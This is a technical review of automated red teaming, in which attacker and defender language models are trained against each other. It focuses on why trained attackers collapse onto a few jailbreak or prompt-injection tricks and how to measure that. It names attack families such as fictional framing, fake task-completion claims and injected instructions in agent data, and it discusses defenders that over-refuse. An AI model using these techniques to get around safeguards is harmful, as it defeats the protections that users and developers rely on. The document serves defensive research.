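# Keeping the attacker diverse when attackers and defenders are trained against each other

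## How attackers and defenders are trained against each other

Adversarial training of a language model means training it on inputs written to make it fail, so that it fails less often against real attacks. In the automated form, a second language model, the attacker, writes those inputs, and the model that developers want to protect, the defender, answers them. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or an ordinary program, decides whether each attack worked, and those decisions are used to train both models. Developers call the search for failures red teaming, and for years they mostly paid people to do it. Automation makes it possible to try more attacks, but a trained attacker tends to settle on a few tricks that work, a problem called diversity collapse. A defender trained on those few tricks may not resist many others.

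*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop built at Microsoft in which an attacker and a defender take turns learning. The attacker, a model with 7 or 14 billion parameters, receives a harmful objective from a public list and an instruction describing a style of attack. It writes a prompt meant to get the objective past the defender, a 7-billion-parameter model, which then replies. GPT-4.1 scores the reply between 0 and 1 for how far it fulfills the objective, and a refusal scores near 0. If the reply scores 0.8, the attacker earns 0.8, plus a separate score for keeping to the objective and the style, and the defender would earn 0.2. The training program compares the scores of several attempts at the same objective and adjusts the attacker's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. After ten such steps, the attacker stays fixed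 while the defender trains for ten steps.

A defender rewarded only for low scores could succeed by refusing every request. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore mix harmless requests into the defender's batches and reward helpful answers to them. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and any claim that a defender is safer needs to come with a figure for over-refusal.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

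The round above is a jailbreak, in which the user disguises a request for help that the model should not give. In a prompt injection, the user is usually innocent. An AI agent working for the user reads hostile instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and follows them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. It also describes a direct kind, in which the user writes a message to try to override the instructions of the developer who deployed the model.

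The judge has to grade harm for a jailbreak, which is a matter of degree, whereas a program can often check the outcome of a prompt injection directly, such as whether private data reached an outside address. A refusal or a safe partial answer is fine against a jailbreak, but refusing is a failure against an injection because the user's task goes undone. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that agents hardened with standard methods can learn to quit whenever the data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the task.

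### Reward and the penalty for drifting

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning. The attacker model is treated as a policy, a probability distribution that assigns π(y|x) to every possible attack y given an objective x. Training samples attacks from this distribution, gives each a numerical reward, and changes the model's parameters to make high-reward attacks more probable. The attacker has no correct attacks to copy and learns only from those it samples, so a kind of attack it never samples never receives a reward.

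Reward alone ruins the distribution. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximization turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, since the best policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

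E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

and both averages run over the attacks that π produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is zero when the trained policy π matches the starting model π_ref, and it grows as π favors outputs that were improbable at the start. The policy that maximizes this sum has a simple form: π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With β = 0.5, an attack with reward 1 gains a factor of about 7 over an attack with reward 0, relative to their odds at the start. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Two attacks that earn the same reward keep their original odds against each other, so at the optimum the penalty preserves whatever variety the starting model had among its successes. A finite training run need not get there.

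In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used penalties of different strengths to train an attacker to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. Before training, 3.7% of its questions succeeded. After reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

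### Comparing attacks within a group

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO draws a group of attempts at the same task and grades each against the others. An attempt with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The loss includes the KL penalty as a separate term.

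Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one objective, 4 succeed with reward 1, and 12 fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.25. For rewards of this success-or-fail kind the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, with k successes in a group of G, which here gives √48/16 ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other counts give:

| Successes out of 16 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
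|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | no update | no update |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the standard deviation of a group's rewards is also the multiplier on the whole group's update. The update is therefore largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when every attempt has the same result. Groups with no update are common when one side is much stronger. An attacker that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 44% of the time, and at a 1% success rate this rises to about 85%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they started with both models untrained. The defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new strategies,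 so they now train the attacker alone first.

The formula does not depend on how an attack worked. If the four successes in the example all use one trick, each still gets +1.73, the same as if they had used four different tricks. If an old trick succeeds on 11 of 16 attempts and an entirely new one succeeds on another, all 12 successes get +0.58.

### Who trains when

In attacker-only training, the defender stays frozen. This suits a developer who wants to test a finished model, or to collect attacks and train a defender on them afterwards. Because the defender doesn't change, one reliable trick can keep working for the whole run.

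When the attacker and defender take turns training, the defender is updated between the attacker's turns. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) alternates this way without reinforcement learning. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts modeled on its earlier successes, and a reward model scored the defender's replies. Prompts that drew unsafe replies became examples for the attacker to imitate in the next round, while replies that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became examples for the defender. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7% compared with a model that had limited safety training. *MAGIC* (2026) also alternates but uses reinforcement learning, freezing each side while the other updates. Turns in these systems range from a full round of data collection and fine-tuning to the ten steps used by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

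In simultaneous co-training, the attacker and defender update together instead of taking turns. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) have the attacker write two versions of each seed request and the defender answer each version twice. A judge picks the better of each pair, and both models update before the next batch. They argue that alternation is inefficient and potentially unstable. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both roles. They make the related argument that in sequential patching, the attacker overfits to obsolete exploits and the defender is always behind.

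The direct evidence is thin and leans slightly the other way. When Bullwinkel and colleagues cut the turn from ten steps to one, the closest their setup comes to simultaneous updating, the defender got a little worse on average. The attack success rate (ASR) against it on DAN, a benchmark of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, rose from 22.9% to 28.2% of prompts. But each figure is an average over three runs with a spread of nearly six points, and the other three benchmarks changed less, two by about one point and one not at all. I would not choose a schedule on that basis, and these results don't rule out a larger effect with longer turns.

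### From a proposal to production

Perez and colleagues trained only the attacker, but they suggested training it together with its target, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. Ge and colleagues tried a version of this a year later, training in rounds. In 2025, Paulus and colleagues introduced online co-training, in which both models learn from attacks as they appear, as did the first version of the work by Liu and colleagues. By then, companies were using trained attackers on deployed products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming with reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI had used successive trained attackers in building every production model since GPT-5.2,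 ending with GPT-Red, which took about as much computation to train as the reinforcement learning of a recent flagship model.

### What the attacker has to supply

Training on more attacks does not necessarily produce a better defender. Zorz reports on an experiment in which researchers from KTH in Stockholm, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo tested two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 agent tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of injections and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's injections was compromised on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

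Eight tasks out of forty is a small gap, and the researchers had picked those forty because simple attacks already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The tools also differ in more than the variety of their output. But the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups, and the researchers offer a plausible explanation. Each tool kept reusing a trick once it had found one, and by their measure both collections stopped producing much that was new early in training.

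Repetitive attacks can teach the defender too narrow a rule. Suppose every injection in the training data tells the agent that the user's task is already finished. The defender can earn full reward by learning to ignore all instructions found in data, as its developers want, or by learning to ignore only that one claim. Only an attack that works by other means will expose the narrower rule. Developers therefore need to know what the attacker must supply during training for the defender to resist new kinds of attack.

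An attack that the defender has "never met" may be new in its wording, its target behavior, or its method. If the attacker puts the claim about the finished task in capitals, or pads it with irrelevant text, only the wording is new. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its tool satisfied its built-in check for variety in this way. If the attacker earlier used the claim to make the agent send a payment and now uses it to make the agent forward a file, the target behavior is new but the method is not. Text that imitates the agent's own private reasoning, which GPT-Red discovered, uses a different method and belongs to another attack family.

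Progress on one benchmark does not always carry over to another. The best co-trained defender of Bullwinkel and colleagues cut the ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, by three quarters, from 18.8% to 4.7%. On the DAN jailbreaks, which were unlike the attacks its attacker produced, the ASR fell by only about two fifths, from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow output may be the cause. A lower ASR on the DAN jailbreaks is possible, since the defender of Paulus and colleagues, built from the same base model, reached 10.3%, though it was trained with a different method as well as a different attacker.

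The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of judgment. An injection that poses as a message from an administrator and one that poses as a system message could count as two families, or as one family of false authority. A developer who counts them as two can train the defender on the first, test it on the second, and report success against an unseen family, even though the defender may have learned only to distrust claims of authority.

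## How to measure the variety of attacks

A developer who wants to catch diversity collapse needs a measure of variety to track while the attacker trains. There are several, and they can move in opposite directions on the same attacks. The easiest to compute compare the texts of the attacks, whereas those closer to what the developer cares about require a list of attack families, which takes judgment to draw up.

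### Word overlap and embedding distance

The simplest methods measure repeated wording. Self-BLEU, which *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) lists among the usual choices, adapts a score from machine translation. It measures how many of the short word sequences in an attack also occur in the attacker's earlier attacks, so a high score means repetition. Jaccard distance compares two attacks at a time. It is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct three-word sequences that appear in both.

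Word overlap catches an attacker that reuses its own wording but misses paraphrase, so an attacker that tells the same lie in new words each time will look varied. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens, has a similar weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a training method that kept token entropy stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy did not change.

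Embedding distance handles paraphrase better. An embedding model turns each attack into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the average distance over all pairs measures the spread of a collection.

However, the vectors mostly reflect topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Pairs of attacks with the same request and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347, a drop about five times as large. With other combinations of embedding model and strategy list, the ratio between the two drops was between two and a little over three.

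An attacker that works through a long list of topics can therefore score well with a single trick. To correct for this, Song and colleagues remove from the vectors all information a linear classifier could use to tell which request an attack serves. Across all AdvBench requests, the trained attackers ADV-LLM and SEMA had similar average distances, 0.305 and 0.338. The correction reduced these to 0.004 for ADV-LLM and 0.174 for SEMA.

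### Attack Diversity Retention

A simpler way to hold the topic fixed is to compare only attacks that pursue the same target behavior. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, does this and measures the trained attacker against its own untrained version. The attacker writes eight attacks for each behavior on a fixed list. For behavior b, let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance over all pairs of valid attacks after u updates of the attacker. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is then

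ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the behaviors for which the trained and the untrained attacker each wrote at least two valid attacks. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread.

Suppose the list has two behaviors. Before training, the mean distances are 0.20 and 0.24, and after training they are 0.10 and 0.18. ADR is (0.10 + 0.18) / (0.20 + 0.24) = 0.28/0.44 = 0.64, a loss of 36% of the spread. Tava's three co-training runs, with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63.

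The sum can hide a collapse on one behavior, so it is worth keeping the ratio for each behavior too. If the distance had fallen from 0.20 to 0.04 on the first behavior and stayed at 0.24 on the second, ADR would also be 0.64, even though the attacker would now be writing nearly the same attack every time for the first behavior. In Tava's runs the loss was broad, as the spread shrank on at least 22 of 25 behaviors.

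ADR also includes valid attacks that failed, so it does not measure the variety of the attacks that work. It cannot rank attackers built from different models, because each attacker is its own baseline, and an attacker that was narrow to begin with can score 1. It also ignores differences between attacks on different behaviors. An attacker that used a different trick for each behavior, and the same trick every time for that behavior, would have a very low ADR even if its attacks together covered many families. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), also measured the distance between attacks on different behaviors to check for this. In its co-trained run that distance fell too, from 0.232 to 0.136, so the attacker was not specializing by behavior.

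### Correcting for length

Longer attacks tend to lie closer together in embedding space. Among the attacks that Tava's untrained attackers wrote, the shortest third of pairs had mean distances of 0.24 to 0.26, and the longest third about 0.20. Trained attackers usually write more, so ADR can fall partly because their attacks are longer. Other kinds of text have the same problem. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which tested diversity scores on human and machine-written text, concludes that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ and that length should be reported with every score.

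The tracing study corrects for attack length by sorting pairs of attacks into length bands, averaging the distances within each band, and combining the bands with fixed weights. In the co-trained run, the average attack grew from 221 to 311 characters over 24 iterations. ADR at iteration 24 was 0.55 without the correction and 0.68 with it, so about 70% of the original fall remains after correcting for length.

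These data leave that share uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.68 runs from 0.54 to 0.83, because most pairs of late attacks fall in the longest band, leaving little to compare in the others. When Tava drew a second set of attacks from the same attacker at the same iteration, the correction moved ADR only from 0.52 to 0.54. Length probably still accounts for some of the narrowing.

### What an attack asks for and how it asks

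An attacker can also settle on a few kinds of harm. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found attackers whose prompts had a fairly high embedding distance but fell into very few harm categories. In the paper's printed examples, the prompts from an attacker trained with a novelty reward are all about breaking into computer networks, and those from an attacker trained to sample attacks in proportion to their reward are all about finding out where people live.

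The proposed remedy is categorical distance. A classifier assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories, or to a twelfth for prompts it judges harmless. Each label becomes a vector with a single 1 and eleven 0s, and categorical distance is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors. The distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, so the average is the share of pairs whose labels differ. Ten attacks split nine to one between two categories score 9/45 = 0.20, and an even split scores 25/45 = 0.56.

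Attacks can be grouped by harm category, meaning the kind of harmful help requested, or by attack family, meaning the technique used to get it. A request for malware and a request for help with fraud belong to different harm categories, but if both are set inside a short story, they belong to the same attack family. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) leaves out harm and classifies attacks by how they get past a model's safety controls. It lists seventeen mechanisms in four families and labels each attack with its dominant mechanism.

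The difference affects what a defender can learn. Yun and colleagues' method, which retrains the defender between rounds, reached 6 of the 11 hazard categories, but most of the attacks they print are plain questions with no disguise. Training on these attacks should help a defender recognize more kinds of harmful request, but there is less reason to expect it to help against a new kind of disguise. Categorical distance is also of little use when the developer supplies the list of target behaviors, as in Tava's studies, because the list largely fixes the categories.

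For prompt injections, *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for agents, separately measures variety in the consequence of an injection, the method it uses, and the place where the agent reads it, such as an email body or a file attachment. An attacker that causes many consequences with a single method would show high variety in consequence but low variety in method.

### Counting distinct attacks

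*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of different attacks that worked, which an average distance doesn't give. It has each attacker write 1,024 prompts, keeps the successful ones, and groups them greedily by the similarity of their embeddings. A prompt joins an existing group if it is similar enough and otherwise starts a new one, and the number of groups is the number of unique attacks. An attacker trained by ordinary reward maximization succeeded with 91.7% of its prompts but had 3 unique attacks.

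For four other attackers, the study also gives embedding distance and Self-BLEU:

| Attacker | Prompts that succeed | Unique attacks | Embedding distance (higher = more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with examples | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

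Stable-GFlowNet, the method Kwon and colleagues propose, ranks first on unique attacks but third on both other diversity measures, because the number of unique attacks depends on how many attacks succeed. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, and nearly every one formed its own group. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950, which fell into 134 groups. If both had stopped at 75 successes, Stable-GFlowNet could not have been ahead, since 75 attacks can form at most 75 groups. Someone collecting training data from a fixed number of prompts would still prefer 134 groups to 75, but the higher count doesn't show that each success is more likely to be new.

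Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes removes this effect. Song and colleagues label the strategies in each successful attack, shuffle the attacks 80 times, and plot the average number of distinct strategies among the first x attacks. Ecologists use the same procedure, called rarefaction, to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. At equal numbers of successes, Song and colleagues' attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA, depending on the model under attack.

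The count of unique attacks also depends on how attacks are grouped, so it means little without the grouping method and threshold. In one comparison by Kwon and colleagues, the greedy method sorted Jailbreak-R1's 79 successful attacks into 78 groups, while a method that looks for dense clusters sorted them into 8. For Stable-GFlowNet, the same two methods gave 107 and 81 groups.

### Shares of attack families

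To measure families directly, a developer has to name them and label each attack. Tava uses short descriptions of seven families, including hypothetical framing (a request presented as fiction or a thought experiment), format transformation (a request for the content as a translation, summary or piece of code) and role play. A program gives each successful attack the label of the nearest description in embedding space, or "Other" if none is close.

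Two numbers can summarize the shares p_k of the families. Normalized entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k divided by ln K, where K is the number of possible labels. It ranges from 0, when all attacks belong to one family, to 1, when all families have equal shares. The Gini–Simpson index is 1 − Σ p_k², the chance that two attacks drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different families. *ASPIRE* reports both because they respond differently to how the attacker's successes are spread. The Gini–Simpson index depends mainly on the most common families and hardly changes when the attacker lands a few hits with rare ones, while normalized entropy is below 1 if the attacker spreads its successes evenly over only some of the families.

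Either summary can leave out something important. Across Tava's three runs combined, hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while format transformation fell from 53% to 16%. Normalized entropy, calculated from the full set of shares, fell only from 0.65 to 0.54. The attacker had replaced one dominant family with another, a change that matters a good deal for a defender training on its output but barely affects the entropy.

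Family shares and ADR can also disagree. At the last checkpoint, two of Tava's runs had almost the same ADR, 0.64 and 0.62. Hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successful attacks in the first run. In the second, it accounted for 32%, contextual manipulation (a harmless-looking backstory around the request) for 30%, and two other families for 19% and 17%. The tracing study reports an even sharper case from one of these runs. The attacker came to use its families more evenly (the Gini–Simpson index rose from 0.60 to 0.72) but repeated itself more within each one (the mean distance between attacks of the same family on the same behavior fell from 0.208 to 0.130).

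The shares are more relevant than ADR to whether a defender will resist new families, but the labels are weaker evidence than they look. Tava's labels come from the same embedding model as ADR, so they are not an independent check, and an attack that combines two techniques gets only one label. *AutoPI* (2026), a red-teaming system for prompt injection, allows several labels for each attack. It assigns them from the text after the run, so they reflect the techniques that appear in the injection rather than those the attacker was told to use. Its coverage measure is the fraction of techniques in its taxonomy with at least one success. A technique that succeeds once counts as much as one that succeeds a hundred times, so *AutoPI* also measures the mean Jaccard distance between the technique sets of successful attacks. If one attack uses techniques A and B and another uses B and C, they share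 one of three techniques, so their distance is 2/3.

A developer can also compare attacks by the prompts on which they succeed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines union coverage as the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. Two variants that each succeed on 40% of the prompts have a union coverage of 40% if they succeed on the same ones and 80% if they have none in common. Measuring union coverage requires neither embeddings nor family labels. However, it can't distinguish two different tricks that work on the same prompts, and it never falls as the developer adds variants.

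### Shared openings

The share of attacks that begin with the same few words is easy to compute, and it was informative in the tracing study's co-trained run. In iterations 7 to 11, the most common opening accounted for only 7% to 16% of the attacker's valid training attacks. In the last four iterations, between 83% and 88% opened with the same four words.

Word overlap showed almost none of this loss of variety. The mean Jaccard distance between attacks on the same behavior was 0.95 after the first iteration and stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value for all 24 iterations in every run. In the co-trained run, embedding distance fell by about half, from 0.211 to 0.109. Overlap stayed flat because attacks with the same opening can still share very few three-word sequences. Two 60-word attacks contain 58 such sequences each, and a shared four-word opening gives them only two in common,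 so their distance is still 1 − 2/114, or about 0.98.

A high opening share is a good sign that the attacks lack variety, but a low one is only weak evidence that they are varied, because an attacker can change its first words and keep the same trick. It probably would do this if the developer rewarded it for new openings.

### What to log

Tava's protocol is a reasonable starting point for a developer setting up a training run. After every attacker update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 behaviors that it never trains on, with the same sampling settings and random seeds each time. The developer then tests all 208 attacks on a frozen copy of the original defender. Scores against the current defender are also useful, but a falling success rate can mean a weaker attacker or a stronger defender.

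The log for each checkpoint should contain:

- **Success at one and at eight tries.** ASR@1 is the share of behaviors for which the first attack succeeds, and ASR@8 the share for which any of the eight does. An attacker whose attacks each succeed independently 20% of the time has an expected ASR@1 of 20% and an ASR@8 of 83%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how such choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions of a benchmark. ASR@8 also stops being informative early. It reached 100% in all three of Tava's runs, when ASR@1 was still 73%, 58% and 81%.
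- **The share of invalid attacks.** Tava accepts attacks of at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters that do not open with a stock refusal. Without such a check, an attacker that has started to produce fragments or refusals can distort the diversity figures.
- **ADR, with the ratio for each behavior and the mean attack length.** A length-corrected ADR is worth adding if the length has changed much.
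- **Family shares among successful attacks, with the number of successes.** Tava's untrained attackers had 20 successes between them, too few for the shares to mean much.
- **The most common opening and its share.** This needs no model at all.

ADR also needs an interval. Tava draws behaviors at random with replacement 2,000 times, keeps each behavior's trained and untrained attacks together, recomputes ADR for every draw, and reports the middle 95% of the results. With 26 behaviors, the intervals were 0.15 to 0.19 wide on average, while ADR typically changed by 0.04 to 0.06 from one checkpoint to the next, so a single drop is not a reason to stop a run. The intervals also don't account for random variation between training runs. In the tracing study, two runs differed by 0.16 in ADR at iteration 2, when their settings were still identical. Training with several seeds would give a developer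 more information than sampling more attacks from one run.

An alarm should depend on more than ADR, because an attacker that has stopped working may also produce a narrow range of attacks. Tava counts diversity as reduced only if ADR and its whole interval are below 0.75 and the run is otherwise healthy. In a healthy run, ASR@1 has risen by at least ten points since the start, the attacks cover at least 90% of the behaviors, and no more than 5% of them are invalid. The defender must also have completed at least two updates, and its over-refusal must not have risen by more than five points. The 0.75 threshold is a convention. At an intermediate check, one run had an ADR of 0.67 but did not count as reduced because its interval reached 0.754. The log should therefore keep the values as well as the verdict.

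Someone should also read a sample of the attacks at regular intervals and sort them by hand. Neither of Tava's studies includes human labels or a second embedding model. Without one of these, it is hard to tell how much of a fall in ADR comes from losing attack families and how much from a change in style.

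## Why a trained attacker narrows

Bullwinkel and colleagues found the narrowing by reading their attackers' outputs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, then had it write eight attacks for each request in a held-out set from AdvBench. In the samples they print, the attacker almost always presents the request as material for a thriller or crime novel and changes little besides the wording. Two published methods for keeping the attacker's token choices varied did not solve the problem.

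They blame the reward, which gives the attacker no incentive to try other framings once one works reliably. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't rule out other causes. They give no diversity score for the untrained attacker, so it isn't clear how much training reduced variety. They also gave the attacker an instruction describing a style of attack and rewarded it for following that style, which could itself keep the attacks alike.

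### Three runs with the same result

Tava's replication removed the style instruction. The attacker, again with 14 billion parameters, was given only the target behavior and a statement that this was an authorized safety evaluation. Its reward was 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Twice in each round, it wrote 16 new attacks on each of 96 behaviors and trained on the results. The defender, the small model Phi-4-mini, then trained once on up to 64 of the successful attacks, each paired with a refusal, and on 32 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Training ran for 12 rounds, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates in total.

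Tava also corrected some known faults of GRPO. For example, the standard loss gives each token in a long output less weight than a token in a short one, which can push a model toward longer outputs. Tava's version weights all tokens equally. It also limits the size of each training job and raises the learning rate gradually at the start. These changes make it less likely that a problem with the optimizer caused the narrowing, but they don't rule it out.

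The table shows Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), which is the share of the untrained attacker's spread that remains. It also shows the share of 26 test behaviors on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender.

| Attacker updates | Run 1: ADR, success | Run 2: ADR, success | Run 3: ADR, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4% | 1, 0% | 1, 0% |
| 8 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
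| 16 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| 24 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

All three attackers lost 37% to 39% of their spread while becoming far more successful. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of their attacks before training to between 13% and 21% at the end, but remained a small minority.

In two of the three runs, ADR rose before it declined. It jumped to 1.41 after one update in the first run and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and it reached 1.66 after two updates in the second. A developer who checked only the early part of either run would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied. Early readings also differed more between runs, with a standard deviation across the three of 0.30 over the first two updates and 0.03 over the last four.

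The end point also calls for caution because Tava chose it after seeing the data. Budget was one reason, but Tava decided to stop after update 22, when every run's ADR and its whole confidence interval were below the 0.75 threshold. Stopping at such a moment favors a clear result. The final test used newly sampled attacks, but they came from the same three attackers, so they can't show whether diversity would have recovered with more training. It had recovered earlier in the first run, where ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18. Still, a fourth run with the same setup, which Tava trained for the tracing study, ended at 0.55, lower than any of these three.

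### Tracing the cause

In the tracing study, Tava compared that fourth run with two variations. In one, the defender never trained. In the other, both models trained, but the attacker's learning rate was halved. All three runs started from the same untrained models and used the same random seed, and each iteration included one attacker update.

| Run | ADR at iteration 12 | ADR at iteration 24 | Attacks that succeed at 12 | Attacks that succeed at 24 |
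|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The success figures cover all 208 test attacks, scored against the original defender. Each kind of run was done only once, so any difference between rows may partly be chance. Tava had planned to compare the runs at iteration 12 but extended them to 24 after seeing the results, which makes the later figures exploratory.

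Tava used these runs and the records of the earlier three to examine six possible causes: the defender's adaptation, the higher success rate of some attacks, reinforcement by the reward, the limit on training examples, the size of the updates, and the diversity measure itself.

#### Defender adaptation

In this setup, the attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender than against one that trained alongside it. Its ADR first dropped below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with co-training, and by iteration 24 the two were about equal. Defender updates therefore delayed narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it. If the attacker narrowed mainly because the defender learned to block attacks and left fewer that worked, it should have kept more variety against the frozen defender. The attacker in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment also narrowed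 against a GPT-4.1 that never changed.

The delay is less certain because the evidence for it comes from a single run with a frozen defender. But at iteration 12, the four runs with a training defender had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89, all above the frozen run's 0.50. The frozen run's higher success rate does not fully explain the gap. At checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, ADR averaged 0.93 with co-training and 0.68 with a frozen defender. At checkpoints where 70% or more succeeded, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51.

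The defender in these runs was also weak. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimizer steps, and in the last four iterations 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks still got through, about the same as against the defender that was never trained. A defender that blocked the attacker's most-used trick might push it toward others, or might leave it with very few. Tava's runs don't show which would happen. They do show that the defender's attack examples became less varied, with the share using hypothetical framing rising from 16% to 56% between rounds 1 and 6 of the co-trained run.

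#### The success edge

Some attacks may work better than others, and any learner that follows success will concentrate on them. To check for this, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar one that the attacker had written for the same behavior in the previous iteration. In all three runs, over iterations 2 to 12, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded. The comparison is within each behavior, so the difference isn't merely due to some behaviors being easier to obtain.

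If defender training removed the advantage of earlier successful attacks, that advantage should shrink right after a defender update. In the co-trained run, it was 14.1 points after an update and 12.7 points otherwise, a difference well within the noise. With so few training steps, the defender may have learned too little to change which attacks worked best.

Attacks that began with the attacker's most common opening words also succeeded more often than the rest, by 5 to 16 percentage points depending on the run and the period. Late in the co-trained run, they succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for all other attacks. So the attacker was abandoning attacks that still worked about half the time, and a defender trained on its output would have seen few of them.

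The source of the edge is unknown. The original defender may be weak against certain framings. Or the judge, a single classifier whose decisions no human checked, may wrongly count certain replies as harmful, in which case the attacker would be narrowing toward the judge's mistakes. The edge could also come from practice, since an attacker that keeps writing one kind of attack may get better at it. The runs did not all end with the same favorite attack type, which suggests that the defender and judge alone don't determine the favorite. Hypothetical framing reached about 60% of the co-trained attacker's test attacks, while the attacker with a frozen defender alternated between hypothetical framing and format transformation.

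#### Reward reinforcement

An advantage changes the attacker only if training acts on it. Tava compared the spread of successful attacks with that of all valid attacks on the same behaviors. A random subset of the valid attacks would have the same spread on average. The successful attacks were closer together in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, and across the new runs their spread was 0.70 to 0.93 times that of all valid attacks. The gap existed from the first iteration, before training could have produced it. In the first three updates of one earlier run, hypothetical framing made up 7% of the attacks but 18% of the successes. By the last three updates, it made up 74% of the attacks.

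GRPO's arithmetic shows how the training signal changes as one pattern spreads. Suppose a share s of the attacks use the pattern, and these succeed more often than the rest by an edge e. The average success rate is then (1 − s)e below the pattern's rate and s·e above the rate of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the average advantages:

pattern: (1 − s)e/σ  others: −s·e/σ

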